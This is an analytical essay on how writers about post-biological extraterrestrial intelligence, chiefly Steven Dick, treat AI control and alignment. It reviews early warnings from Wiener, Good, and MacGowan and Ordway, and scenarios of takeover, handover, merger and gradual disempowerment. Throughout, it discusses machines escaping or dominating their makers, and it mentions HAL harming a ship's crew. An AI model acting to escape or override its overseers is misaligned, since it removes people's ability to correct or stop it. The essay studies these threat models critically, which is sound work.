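# How writers on post-biological extraterrestrial intelligence treat control over AI and the alignment problem

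## The post-biological argument and the question of who is in control

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, SETI for short, is the attempt to find other technological civilizations by their radio transmissions, their laser pulses or the physical traces of their technology. A small number of scientists have kept at it for more than half a century. They had no confirmed signal when the astronomer Seth Shostak (2017), in *Introduction*, an editorial to a set of symposium papers, reviewed the effort. Most searchers have pictured the senders as living creatures, perhaps older and wiser than humans, but flesh and blood all the same. Some writers on SETI think this picture is wrong. In their view most of the intelligence in the universe is post-biological: it began with biological species, and machines now carry it on. Their versions differ, but the argument underneath runs roughly like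 this:

1. Technological civilizations exist elsewhere in the universe.
2. Most of them are far older than ours.
3. Culture, and technology with it, changes much faster than biology.
4. A civilization that has radio soon builds machines that outthink it.
5. Therefore most intelligence in the universe is artificial.

Steps 1 to 4 end with a civilization that owns very clever machines. Step 5 describes a universe in which machines have replaced the biological species that built them, but the list has no step in which this replacement happens.

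Step 5 can also be read more weakly, as a claim that most thinking happens in computers. That wouldn't require machines to have replaced biological beings, since a species with a billion obedient computers would satisfy it. But the argument usually comes with the stronger reading, that the civilizations themselves have become artificial.

Steven Dick, a historian of science, made the case for post-biological extraterrestrial intelligence at length in *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* (2003), which NASA reprinted in 2009 as *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. Shostak, of the SETI Institute, argued in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009) that synthetic intelligence follows so soon after communication technology that there may be only a very brief period in which to detect biological senders. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury started from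 Dick's Intelligence Principle, which holds that improving intelligence is the chief driver of cultural evolution. Their *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (*New Astronomy*, 2006) used the principle to work out where in the Galaxy to look. The philosopher Susan Schneider wrote *Alien minds* (2015) for a book that Dick edited, and cited all of the others for the claim that the most sophisticated civilizations will be post-biological. Her shorter essay of December 2016, which Nautilus ran again as *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), also discusses whether anyone could control such an intelligence.

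These writers don't all mean the same thing by "post-biological". Dick calls the universe post-biological if most of its intelligent beings are no longer flesh and blood. Schneider also counts a biological mind that reaches superintelligence through purely biological enhancements, so by her definition a species could become post-biological without machines controlling anything.

### Ages, lifetimes and the silence

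Dick supports step 2 with evidence from astronomy. He takes the universe to be 13.7 billion years old and the oldest Sun-like stars to be about 12.5 billion. If intelligence then needs some five billion years to evolve, as it may have on Earth, the first could have appeared about seven and a half billion years ago, and the first in our own galaxy four to five billion years ago. The other estimates he collects run from 1.7 to 8 billion years. Most of these are upper limits on how old a civilization could be if nothing ended it first.

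Whether anything does is the business of *L*, the last term of the Drake equation. The equation estimates *N*, the number of technological civilizations in the galaxy, as a product:

$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

The first three factors are the rate at which suitable stars form, the fraction of them with planets, and the number of suitable planets in each system. The next three are the fraction of those planets on which life appears, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence emerges, and the fraction of those on which a technological civilization develops. *L* is the lifetime of such a civilization. There is almost no evidence about *L*, because humans are the only known example and a century of radio shows only that it can reach a hundred years.

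Dick gets his most striking number from *L*. If civilizations stay biological for about a thousand years and intelligence has had about a billion years to develop, then only one civilization in a million is biological. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every civilization becomes post-biological, a step missing from the argument. If one in a hundred kept its machines as instruments and lasted as long as the rest, the biological share would be about one in a hundred, ten thousand times Dick's figure. Most civilizations would still be post-biological, but not nearly all of them.

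The other background to the argument is Fermi's paradox, named after a question that the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950. A civilization with space travel could settle the whole galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the ages above, so one should already have reached us, but none has. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler concluded that no such civilizations exist, and Tipler wanted SETI programs abandoned. The post-biological argument offers another explanation, which is that other civilizations exist but consist of machines, and expectations drawn from the psychology of living things don't apply to them.

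Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, puts a recent version of this into an equation. It replaces *L* with a detection window, the time during which a civilization's technology stays within the range that human instruments can pick up:

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Here α is the rate of technological growth, and the two *K* values are the lowest and highest detectable levels of technology. Garrett assumes the highest is a million times the lowest. If technology doubles every five years, a civilization is detectable for about a century. If it doubles every year, as it might once a superintelligent AI is improving itself, the civilization is detectable for only about twenty years. On this model, we could fail to detect any civilizations even if the galaxy were full of long-lived ones.

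Steps 3 and 4 are extrapolated from a single case. Dick notes that the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, while culture has changed beyond recognition. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) says AI is now evolving at about a million times the speed of biological evolution. Shostak puts the time between a species' first radio and its first thinking machine at a century or two. Schneider allows a few hundred years for the whole transition to post-biological life and acknowledges that the human experience is the only example available.

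### The step in between

The missing step, from machines outthinking their makers to machines escaping their control, is easy to overlook because the first seems to imply the second. As Dick reports it, Tipler expected any advanced civilization to fill the galaxy with self-reproducing automata as intelligent as humans, "but still under control of an intelligent flesh-and-blood species." Tipler thus accepted the long timescales, the spacefaring and the thinking machines without concluding that the makers would lose control. These automata only match human intelligence, so a defender of the post-biological view can reply that control fails at some point above that level. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about control and needs its own argument.

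Garrett addresses the question of control in two sentences. If humanity can steer AI, the consequences for science could be profound. "Even if control proves elusive," a post-biological civilization might emerge and continue to evolve independently of its human origins. Both cases lead to the same rapid growth, which the paper discusses next.

### Control and alignment

Control and alignment tend to get confused at this point. Control here means the makers' continuing power to decide what their AI systems do, and to correct or stop them. This is narrower than the ordinary engineering sense, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives as managing or regulating a running system's behaviour to reach a desired outcome, as a thermostat does. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its makers intend or value, whether or not they can still stop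 it.

Control and alignment can each exist without the other. Suppose a mining system's only aim is to raise as much ore as possible, and it would drain its makers' reservoirs to do so, but it halts whenever they tell it to. Its makers have full control of a misaligned system. Now suppose a system runs a planet's farms, hospitals and courts just as the inhabitants would wish, but none of them can overrule it. That system is aligned, but the inhabitants have lost control. The second case complicates the post-biological argument, because the biological species is alive and flourishing while a machine makes every decision that matters. Whether that civilization is post-biological depends on whether the term describes who exists or who makes the decisions.

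The literature on AI risk also often leaves control undefined and describes its loss in close connection with misalignment, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Schneider uses "the control problem" to mean the question of how to control an AI that is both inscrutable and vastly more intelligent than its makers. This is control in the narrow sense, and solving the problem would not settle what the AI wants.

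### Four routes and a fifth outcome

There are at least four ways to get from clever machines to absent or powerless makers.

On the first route, loss of control, AI comes to dominate against its makers' wishes. Schneider's essay reports the fear, credited to Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others, that a superintelligent AI could rewrite its own programming and outthink any safeguard. Alignment matters a great deal on this route, since a system that shared its makers' aims would have much less reason to fight them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control more broadly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition, which would cover the benevolent planet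 above even if its inhabitants had asked for the arrangement.

In a handover, the makers come to regard their machines as heirs, or simply as better at governing, and knowingly give them power. Their control has not failed up to that point, but they can still misjudge what the machines will do afterwards, when nobody can take back control.

In the merger route, the makers become the machines through implants, gradual replacement of the brain, or uploading. Dick cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil for this view, who expected AI to take over through humans who willingly have their brains scanned and then live on as software. The question of who controls whom mostly disappears if the person survives the procedure. But if an upload is only a copy, merger looks more like the makers handing over control to machines without realising it.

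Competitive displacement can happen without AIs revolting or anyone deciding on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen on Earth. Economies and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. Once AI does the work more cheaply, a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Growing economic power then brings influence over law and culture, which removes the obvious means of resisting.

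Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because no single AI in this scenario has to seek power or disobey anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. In a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

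The fifth outcome is that none of this happens and the makers keep tool AI, meaning highly capable systems that remain their instruments. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, lists this first among three possibilities, as AI that is "the helper of a biological species that retains control." In the second, which fits none of the four routes, biological and artificial beings evolve side by side and the interests of both continue to count. The third is a takeover that leaves biology insignificant. Zuckerman assigns no probabilities to the three, and it is hard to see how one could estimate them.

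### Four ways to treat the step

A writer who wants to reach step 5 has to do something about the gap, and there are four things to do.

A writer may **argue** for the step by giving reasons why such machines would displace their makers. Kulveit and colleagues do not write about extraterrestrials, but they show what such an argument requires by naming the pressures and explaining why the usual remedies would fail.

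The premise that AI takes control may be borrowed from a forecaster of AI on Earth. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) cites the physicist Max Tegmark for "a nonzero chance" that AI will overtake and dominate this planet. In the next sentence it equates advanced civilizations with civilizations based on AI or dominated by it. A nonzero chance on one planet does not justify that equation. A forecast can be borrowed more carefully, but the resulting claim is never stronger than the original forecast, and it also assumes that what holds for humans holds for every other civilization.

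It may be **assumed**, as Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) do openly in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*. They report on a meeting about vast computing minds powered by black holes, which started from the hypothesis that such minds might be an inevitable consequence, at least somewhere, of biological life evolving into post-biological life. Dick is a co-author. They come close to the alignment problem in a single clause, where they write that an engineered mind "may or may not inherit the motivations of those who created it." They suggest that the difference could affect what astronomers observe, and leave open which is more likely.

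Or the writer may **set the step aside as irrelevant**, because they think the conclusion holds whoever is in control. Garrett does so with the phrase "whether guided or emergent", and Ćirković and Bradbury do so when they decline to decide whether advanced civilizations are computers or merely have them. This can be sound if a search depends only on how much heat a civilization gives off, since it may make no difference who is in control. It probably does make a difference if the question is whether anyone out there wishes to talk, or wishes humans harm. An author can also treat the step differently in different places, for example by arguing for it on Earth and then assuming it for the rest of the galaxy.

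## What had been said about controlling intelligent machines before 2003

People had been raising the question of control over machines for a long time, so Dick and Shostak can't be excused for skipping it on the grounds that it was new. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler complained of the machines that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them", in a passage that Dick himself quotes. In Butler's account, people end up serving machines, even machines that want nothing, because they spend more and more of their lives tending and developing them. This is close to competitive displacement.

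Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning in which Alan Turing imagined machines that think better than people do. Turing suggested that people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but that even then the species would feel "greatly humbled". Burck (1964) described a similar worry in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, listing among the three major fears about computers that they would grow intelligent and creative enough to leave most people humiliatingly inferior.

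None of these writers used the terms "alignment" or "the control problem", which became standard in AI only in the 2010s. They wrote about subservience, purposes, aims and docility. So it's fair to ask whether the later SETI authors dealt with the problems these terms describe, but not whether they used the terms.

### MacGowan and Ordway's dilemma

The bluntest early statement about intelligent machines came from the literature on extraterrestrial life, in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), by Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay written soon after the book came out, quotes their claim that a general-purpose digital computer "can think in every sense of the word". *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, describes MacGowan as an aerospace computer scientist, formerly at the Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, who took thinking to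 consist of information-processing functions.

Dick cites them as forerunners of his own view and quotes their conclusion that once a biological society has developed very clever automata, it has to accept being "completely dominated and controlled" by them. A society that wanted to avoid this, they thought, would have to keep its automata "distinctly subnormal in intellectual capacity" and regularly destroy them or wipe their memories.

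Set out as a dilemma, the argument is something like this:

1. A society that builds automata either lets them become highly intelligent or keeps them distinctly less intelligent than itself.
2. If it lets them become highly intelligent, they will dominate it.
3. If it keeps them dull, and regularly destroys or wipes them, it stays in control but never gets the help of a mind better than its own.
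4. So no society can have highly intelligent machines and also control them.

If this is right, tool AI is impossible. MacGowan and Ordway give no reason in the passage for wiping a machine that is already dull. Presumably they thought a machine with a long memory would learn and not stay dull.

Step 2 is where I think most of the trouble lies, because it makes no mention of what the automata want.

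Intelligence helps a machine achieve its aims, but whether it uses that intelligence to dominate anyone depends on what those aims are. If anyone could build a machine that was cleverer than any living person but aimed only to obey its makers, it would be a counterexample to the idea that greater intelligence leads to domination. More power may make almost any aim easier to pursue, but that is a claim about aims, and MacGowan and Ordway don't make it here.

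Step 2 does look easier to defend on a different reading of domination. If a machine's advice is always better than its makers' own judgement, they may come to follow it in everything, and the machine then makes every decision, whatever its goals are. Alignment wouldn't prevent this kind of domination. But the society would still exist, like the well-run planet whose inhabitants cannot overrule their machine. So even if MacGowan and Ordway are right, astronomers need another reason to expect that the biological species no longer exists.

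### Wiener on purposes

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already supplied much of what the dilemma lacks. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article, Wiener (1960) attacked the view that a machine can put out only what people put in and so must always remain under their control. His main example was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

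Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is escape in a rather weak sense, since the program could only play checkers and its programmer could still switch it off. The example suggests why MacGowan and Ordway wanted to clear machines' memories, but it also shows that a machine can outdo its maker at an intellectual task without dominating anyone.

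Wiener argued that an off switch is not enough for control, because the operator also has to know when to use it. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is much less intelligent than its owner, and wiping its memory would not have prevented the bankruptcy. Keeping machines stupid may prevent them from dominating people, but it doesn't guarantee that their makers can stop them in time.

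Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running must take great care to give it "the purpose which we really desire", and not an imitation of it. He was describing what is now called the alignment problem, and he tied it to control, because the less the makers can intervene, the more depends on their having chosen the right purpose. His gravest example was a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

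Wiener came closest to MacGowan and Ordway when he compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. The comparison is imperfect because the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, whereas the makers of a machine can at least try to choose its purposes. Wiener's examples of the factory and the war game show how they might choose badly.

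### Good's condition

The statistician I. J. Good returned to the question three times in a few years, and his answer changed. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings." He was calling for alignment but offered no method for achieving it.

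In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good asked that the machines be "properly 'motivated'". To the objection that a thing without pleasure or pain cannot have motives, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had them, and that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain anyway. He also wanted there eventually to be a single machine under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he presumed the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to join together. It's hard to tell how serious he was about this, but a merger decided on by the machines fits badly with control by the United Nations.

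Good's best-known statement on controlling intelligent machines is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

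This condition is odd because the makers don't know how to control the machine and must ask it, but its answer is useful only if it is already cooperative. Its docility would have to come from how they design or train it. Good expected them to teach it with positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child, but he didn't explain why this should make it docile. A machine can also be docile without aiming to serve human beings, like the mining system that halts on command.

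Taking an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, Good suggested valuing the machine at a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought the human race might survive indefinitely or might become redundant. Yet his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* complains that people who quote Good's remark about the last invention usually leave out the docility clause, but Good also left it out when he repeated the remark in his conclusions.

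Good's condition describes a machine far more intelligent than its makers that still lets them control it, a possibility that MacGowan and Ordway exclude. Neither they nor Good gave an argument about whether such a machine is possible. Good's paper was still known a decade before Dick wrote, when Vernor Vinge quoted it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

### The astronomers

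Some founders of SETI also worried about AI. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau 2024), whose thesis is that SETI scientists projected earthly fears onto the cosmos, quotes the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky. In 1965 Shklovsky warned that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization", any of which might be fatal, and gave as an example a crisis caused by the creation of artificial intelligent beings. He therefore saw such a crisis as a reason why *L* might be short. But if the artificial beings outlive their makers, technology may continue, and *L* need not be short.

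A year later Shklovsky (now spelled Shklovskii) and Carl Sagan published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, with a last chapter on artificial intelligence and galactic civilizations. Charbonneau quotes their prediction that humans will probably one day create artificial beings much like themselves but more advanced, longer-lived and "capable of self-improvement". Dick quotes their point that interstellar radio conversation is unsatisfactory for beings who live for decades but much more interesting for those who live far longer. These passages present artificial beings as promising correspondents and no longer mention the fatal crisis, though whether such beings bring one or the other depends largely on how they treat their makers. Dick found the book's treatment of AI very general and thought its more exciting chapters had overshadowed it. Readers could easily have come across the harsher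 view, however, because Physics Today's *Is anybody out there?* reviewed the book together with MacGowan and Ordway's.

In 1971 American and Soviet scientists held their first joint conference on SETI, at Byurakan in Soviet Armenia. Charbonneau reports that they spent part of an afternoon discussing AI and how it might revolutionize or destroy the world, but does not say who argued what. SETI researchers, and not only computer scientists, were therefore already discussing the danger.

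One computer scientist, McCarthy, did bring the two subjects together. *Possible Forms of Intelligence* (1971) considers, from an AI specialist's perspective, what sort of minds humans might communicate with. *Notes on Intelligence in the Universe* (1977) begins by claiming that alien intelligence will resemble human intelligence in its qualitative features, because similar problems call for similar methods. But it also claims that alien motivation may be vastly different, because much of human motivation has nothing to do with surviving in a technological culture. McCarthy was writing about aliens in general, but applied to machines and their makers, this distinction undermines step 2 of the dilemma, since knowing how well a machine thinks would tell us little about its goals.

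The post-biological argument was also in print well before 2003, but without the question of control. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a 1978 essay in Time, Robert Jastrow of NASA predicted that a new species would surpass humans as humans had surpassed *Homo erectus*, and that it would more likely be made of silicon than of flesh. This would take about a million years, and most planets are billions of years older than the Earth. But unlike *Homo erectus*, humans would be designing their successors and would have some say in what they were like.

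### Tipler's probes

Tipler's self-reproducing probes, from about 1980, are as intelligent as humans but stay under the control of their biological makers. MacGowan and Ordway would have called this impossible, since they thought machines could be controlled only if they were distinctly less intelligent than their makers. Dick reports this control as part of Tipler's scenario but mentions nothing that would ensure it.

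Distance makes it hard to see how the makers of an interstellar probe could control it. If a probe fifty light-years away reports a fault, its makers hear of it fifty years later, and their order to stop takes another fifty years to arrive. In Wiener's example, a delay of six months ruined the factory owner. The makers can't wipe the probes' memories themselves, and if they send other machines to do it, they have to control those too. They can rely only on what they built into the probe before launch. It has to keep pursuing their purposes without correction and pass those purposes on intact to every copy it makes. In practice, controlling the probe would have to mean something much closer to aligning it.

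Tipler's conclusion that extraterrestrials don't exist may hold even if civilizations lose control of their probes, because runaway probes would presumably spread through the galaxy too, and we have found none here. The conclusion is weaker if civilizations foresee losing control. A species that doubted it could trust its probes might never launch any, and then we could infer nothing from their absence about whether the species exists.

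Dick reports that in 1994 Tipler expected a machine at least as intelligent as a human within thirty-odd years. Tipler thought such machines would improve human well-being and would not necessarily take over. Dick also cites MacGowan and Ordway, who thought highly intelligent machines were bound to dominate their makers.

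## Dick: replacement through the drive for greater intelligence

Dick's 2003 paper is about what a civilization becomes if it lasts long enough, and his answer is machines. He thought SETI scientists had considered the evolution of stars and of life but left out the evolution of culture, even though they repeatedly told people that extraterrestrials would be far older than humans. To correct this, he proposed "Stapledonian thinking", named after Olaf Stapledon, the British author whose novels *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937) follow minds and societies over astronomical timescales. Because this was his subject, Dick never says whether he sides with Tipler or with MacGowan and Ordway, and readers have to infer his views on controlling machines from passing remarks.

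### Age, survival and selection

Dick's premises are that extraterrestrial civilizations could be billions of years old, that they last more than a hundred years and probably much longer, and that cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces "something far beyond biological intelligence".

The ages are only upper limits, so a lot depends on whether civilizations survive. Dick thinks some part of civilization would come through a nuclear war in good enough shape that nobody would have to start again from the Stone Age. He says a comet or asteroid big enough to bring civilization down might strike every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. A civilization that had moved even a small, self-sufficient part of itself into space could survive those too. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie,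 who gave civilization a 70 percent chance of lasting another five centuries and thought it might then last for millions of years.

AI isn't on this list of dangers, although Shklovsky had put it on his in 1965. The omission fits the way Dick counts *L*, the lifetime of a technological civilization. A planet of machines is still technological, so *L* would continue even if a civilization's machines killed all its people. Most people would call that the end of the world, but Dick's method counts it as a change of stage within the same civilization.

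Dick's third premise is about advantage as well as speed. Individuals, groups and societies all try to know more than their rivals, and *Homo sapiens*, with its larger brain, outcompeted the other hominids. Dick expects the same to hold in cultural evolution. He has most of the parts of a selection argument, though he doesn't set it out as one. Some civilizations will build thinking machines and others will refuse. Those that refuse are limited by their brains, and eventually they lose out to a rival or fail to deflect a comet that a more intelligent civilization would have deflected. So any civilization that survives for a million years has probably improved its intelligence a great deal, and has probably done so with machines, since brains have limits that machines don't.

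This is a pretty good argument that old civilizations have powerful AI, and it works even if many civilizations never want any. But it isn't evidence about who controls the AI.

### A principle that Dick adopts

The premise about culture depends on the Intelligence Principle. According to this principle, the effort to preserve, extend and pass on a society's knowledge and intelligence is the main driver of cultural change, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved."

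Dick acknowledges that the Principle has little support. He describes two broad models of cultural evolution: the Spencerian, in which societies progress through definite stages from simple to complex, and the Darwinian, in which they vary and compete with no particular direction. He then reviews recent Darwinian attempts, including sociobiology, models that borrow the mathematics of population genetics, and memetics, which treats ideas as replicators like genes. He concludes that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, and that even a good one couldn't predict the future of our own culture, let alone that of extraterrestrials. He therefore extrapolates present trends with the help of a few very general evolutionary ideas, and at this point he says that he will "adopt" the Principle.

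Dick acknowledges that the Principle is an assumption, but he isn't quite consistent about how strong it is. He calls intelligence "the" central driving force of cultural evolution in the body of the paper but "a" central driving force in the summary. If intelligence is only one driver among several, piety, comfort or a wish to stay in charge could sometimes outweigh it. Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, accepts the Principle but holds that nobody can predict whether an alien culture would reject the post-biological phase on religious or philosophical grounds.

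Dick calls the Principle a hybrid of the two models. It has no fixed stages, but it has a direction, because cultural change is "governed by mind" and therefore "goal-oriented". This is awkward for a theory of replacement, because until the machines take over, the governing minds are their makers', and most makers would presumably prefer not to be displaced. If they are displaced anyway, it must be because they made a mistake, were caught in a race that nobody could leave, or changed their minds about what they wanted. We can't tell from a general drive toward intelligence which of these will happen, if any.

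### The thousand-year table

Dick summarizes the resulting picture in a table of stages:

| *L* (years) | Stage of cultural evolution | Effect on SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but at a level comparable to ours, and a search by radio or light could work |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and biology (cyborg) | Hybrid techniques |
| Over 1,000 | Post-biological | Advanced AI, and direct contact by radio or light is unlikely |

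Dick measures a civilization's age from the beginning of its electronic computer age, which on Earth nearly coincided with the beginning of radio. A civilization that collapses within a few hundred years does not have time to design, build and launch its intelligent machines. One that survives somewhat longer goes through a transition that includes cyborgs and genetically engineered people. After a thousand years, he thinks, a civilization has "almost certainly" become post-biological.

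The thousand years come from forecasts about Earth. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines as complex as humans within a century, and Tipler expected them sooner. A thousand years is therefore a cautious estimate, by roughly a factor of ten, of how long it takes to build a mind. But the table includes no separate allowance for how long it takes for the builders to be replaced, or for the possibility that they never are. The forecasts would justify writing "advanced AI exists" in the last row, but Dick has written "post-biological" there.

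The estimate that only one civilization in a million is biological uses the thousand-year figure from the same table, so it too depends on nearly every surviving civilization making the transition. Dick says the estimate results from applying the Principle and "the insights of Moravec, Kurzweil, and Tipler among others" to the whole universe. Tipler supports only part of this argument, because he expected intelligent machines but not necessarily that they would take over.

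Dick also says that his argument assumes no more than standard SETI does about how often intelligence evolves. That's true, since his extra assumptions concern what happens after it evolves. In his conclusions he names two, the Intelligence Principle and "strong AI", by which he means that machines can equal or exceed human intelligence. The argument also needs a third assumption, that such machines don't keep working for whoever built them.

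### Usurped, uploaded or outcompeted

Dick relies on quotation to discuss loss of control. After MacGowan and Ordway, he turns to Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which forecasts a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Yet in the same passages Moravec promises that what awaits us is "not oblivion", and that we can "take pride" in machines that call themselves our descendants. Moravec thus describes the machines both as usurpers, who take power from people who want to keep it, and as children who inherit it. Dick repeats both descriptions without comment.

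Dick also repeats Moravec's analogy with the origin of life, in which machines will take over from us just as DNA or RNA may have taken over from a more primitive system, such as clay. The analogy leaves out the point in dispute, which is control. Clay had no goals and could not have stopped DNA, but makers can foresee a takeover and might prevent it.

Dick identifies strong AI, which the philosopher John Searle and others had disputed, as the weak point in Moravec's forecast. He replies that strong AI will seem more plausible the more time there is to develop it, and that extraterrestrials have had plenty of time. This is a reasonable reply to doubts about whether such machines can be built. It's less clear how more time affects control over them, since a long-lived civilization has longer to learn how to manage its machines but also more chances to fail.

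Kurzweil describes a merger in which people willingly upload themselves. The cyborgs in the middle row of Dick's table also point toward merger, but Dick doesn't explain how they give way to pure machines around the year 1,000. The cyborgs might replace their remaining biological parts one at a time, or something that was never biological might replace them.

The competitive route is Dick's own. He writes that any society given the chance to increase its intelligence would take it, or would fail to do so "at its own peril". The peril may come from a rival society with better AI, but the winners could then be biological and firmly in control of their machines. A few lines earlier, though, Dick warns that a failure to improve intelligence could end cultural evolution "in the presence of competing forces like AI", which makes AI itself the rival. But an AI that competes with a society is already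 outside that society's control, so on this reading the competition presupposes loss of control and does not explain it. Building more AI as a defence against AI would also be odd, unless the builders meant to merge with it.

The routes to replacement aren't very compatible. In MacGowan and Ordway's account, society still exists but automata rule it. In Moravec's, the human race is gone. In Kurzweil's, it has moved into the computer by choice, and in Dick's, the losers of the competition may have lost to other people. The timing also conflicts. Kurzweil's forecast requires machines that can run a human mind to stay cooperative until everyone has been scanned, but MacGowan and Ordway would have expected such machines to be in command already.

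Dick's different routes all lead to the same outcome, but they leave out the possibility that a civilization may keep its machines as instruments. Dick himself reports such a case in Tipler's probes. The variety of routes would strengthen his conclusion if together they covered nearly all the possibilities, because the conclusion then wouldn't depend on which route a civilization took.

Dick doesn't choose between a future in which people willingly upload themselves and one in which they die fighting their robots, and perhaps he didn't feel he had to. He suggests extending the word "humanity" to include our artificial progeny, and by that definition humanity survives in both cases.

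### Moral brakes

Dick acknowledges one objection, that moral and ethical concerns may restrain technology more than Moravec and Kurzweil expect. He points out that Americans already quarrel over abortion, a small matter compared with the replacement of the species. He mentions the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) called for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature, and adds that biotechnology is mild compared with what AI might do.

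Dick answers in one sentence that these objections ignore cultural evolution, and that in the long run they may "lose their impact" as the Intelligence Principle takes effect.

As it stands, this argument is circular. Someone who thinks societies can permanently regulate a technology already rejects the Principle that whatever intelligence can be improved will be improved, so the Principle can't be used as evidence against them. It's also hard to see why morality and law should be treated as outside obstacles to cultural evolution. They are products of culture too, and some are very durable. People still keep dietary laws that are more than two thousand years old.

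A better version of the reply would use the long timescales that Dick cares about. A ban on intelligent machines has to hold in every century. If the chance that it lapses in any given century is *p*, then the chance that it survives for *n* centuries is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With *p* at 10 percent, the ban has about a 35 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a one in 30,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from century to century and that nobody can restore the ban once it has lapsed. Both assumptions are open to doubt, but the calculation is still a fair reason to think that abstention rarely lasts for millions of years.

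This argument defeats a policy of not building the machines. Fukuyama wanted to restrain a technology, and the ethical brakes in Dick's paper would likewise slow or stop development. Neither discusses how a society that builds the machines might keep them doing what it wants. Dick doesn't attempt the same calculation for a loss of control, with *p* as the chance that control fails in a given century. That would require justifying the value of *p* and explaining why the makers could never recover.

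Dick does give a reason to doubt confident forecasts of every kind. Nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted space travel or genetic engineering, because the concepts didn't exist yet, and the next thousand years will probably bring concepts that we can't yet imagine. He nevertheless expects AI to remain a dominant factor in the year 3001. He may be right, but those new concepts could easily include a dependable way of controlling AI.

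### Asimov, the Berserkers and HAL

Dick comes closest to the alignment problem when, having concluded that the universe is post-biological, he asks what its inhabitants are like. They repair and upgrade themselves and pass on everything they know to the next generation, which makes them effectively immortal. Dick writes that such beings have a capacity for "great good or evil" on a scale that no biological species could match. They will keep improving their knowledge and intelligence, but how they use both is "a value question no less than for humans."

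Dick separates intelligence from values, as McCarthy had done for aliens in general, and so avoids the common mistake of assuming that a more intelligent machine must be kinder. He takes his examples from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots cross the galaxy trying to influence events for the better, subject to the Laws of Robotics. Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which Dick describes as not quite AI, are machines with a single directive to seek out life and destroy it. David Brin had pointed out that such probes would explain why we have not detected extraterrestrials. Another example is HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, "a disastrous postbiological" that harms the humans aboard its ship.

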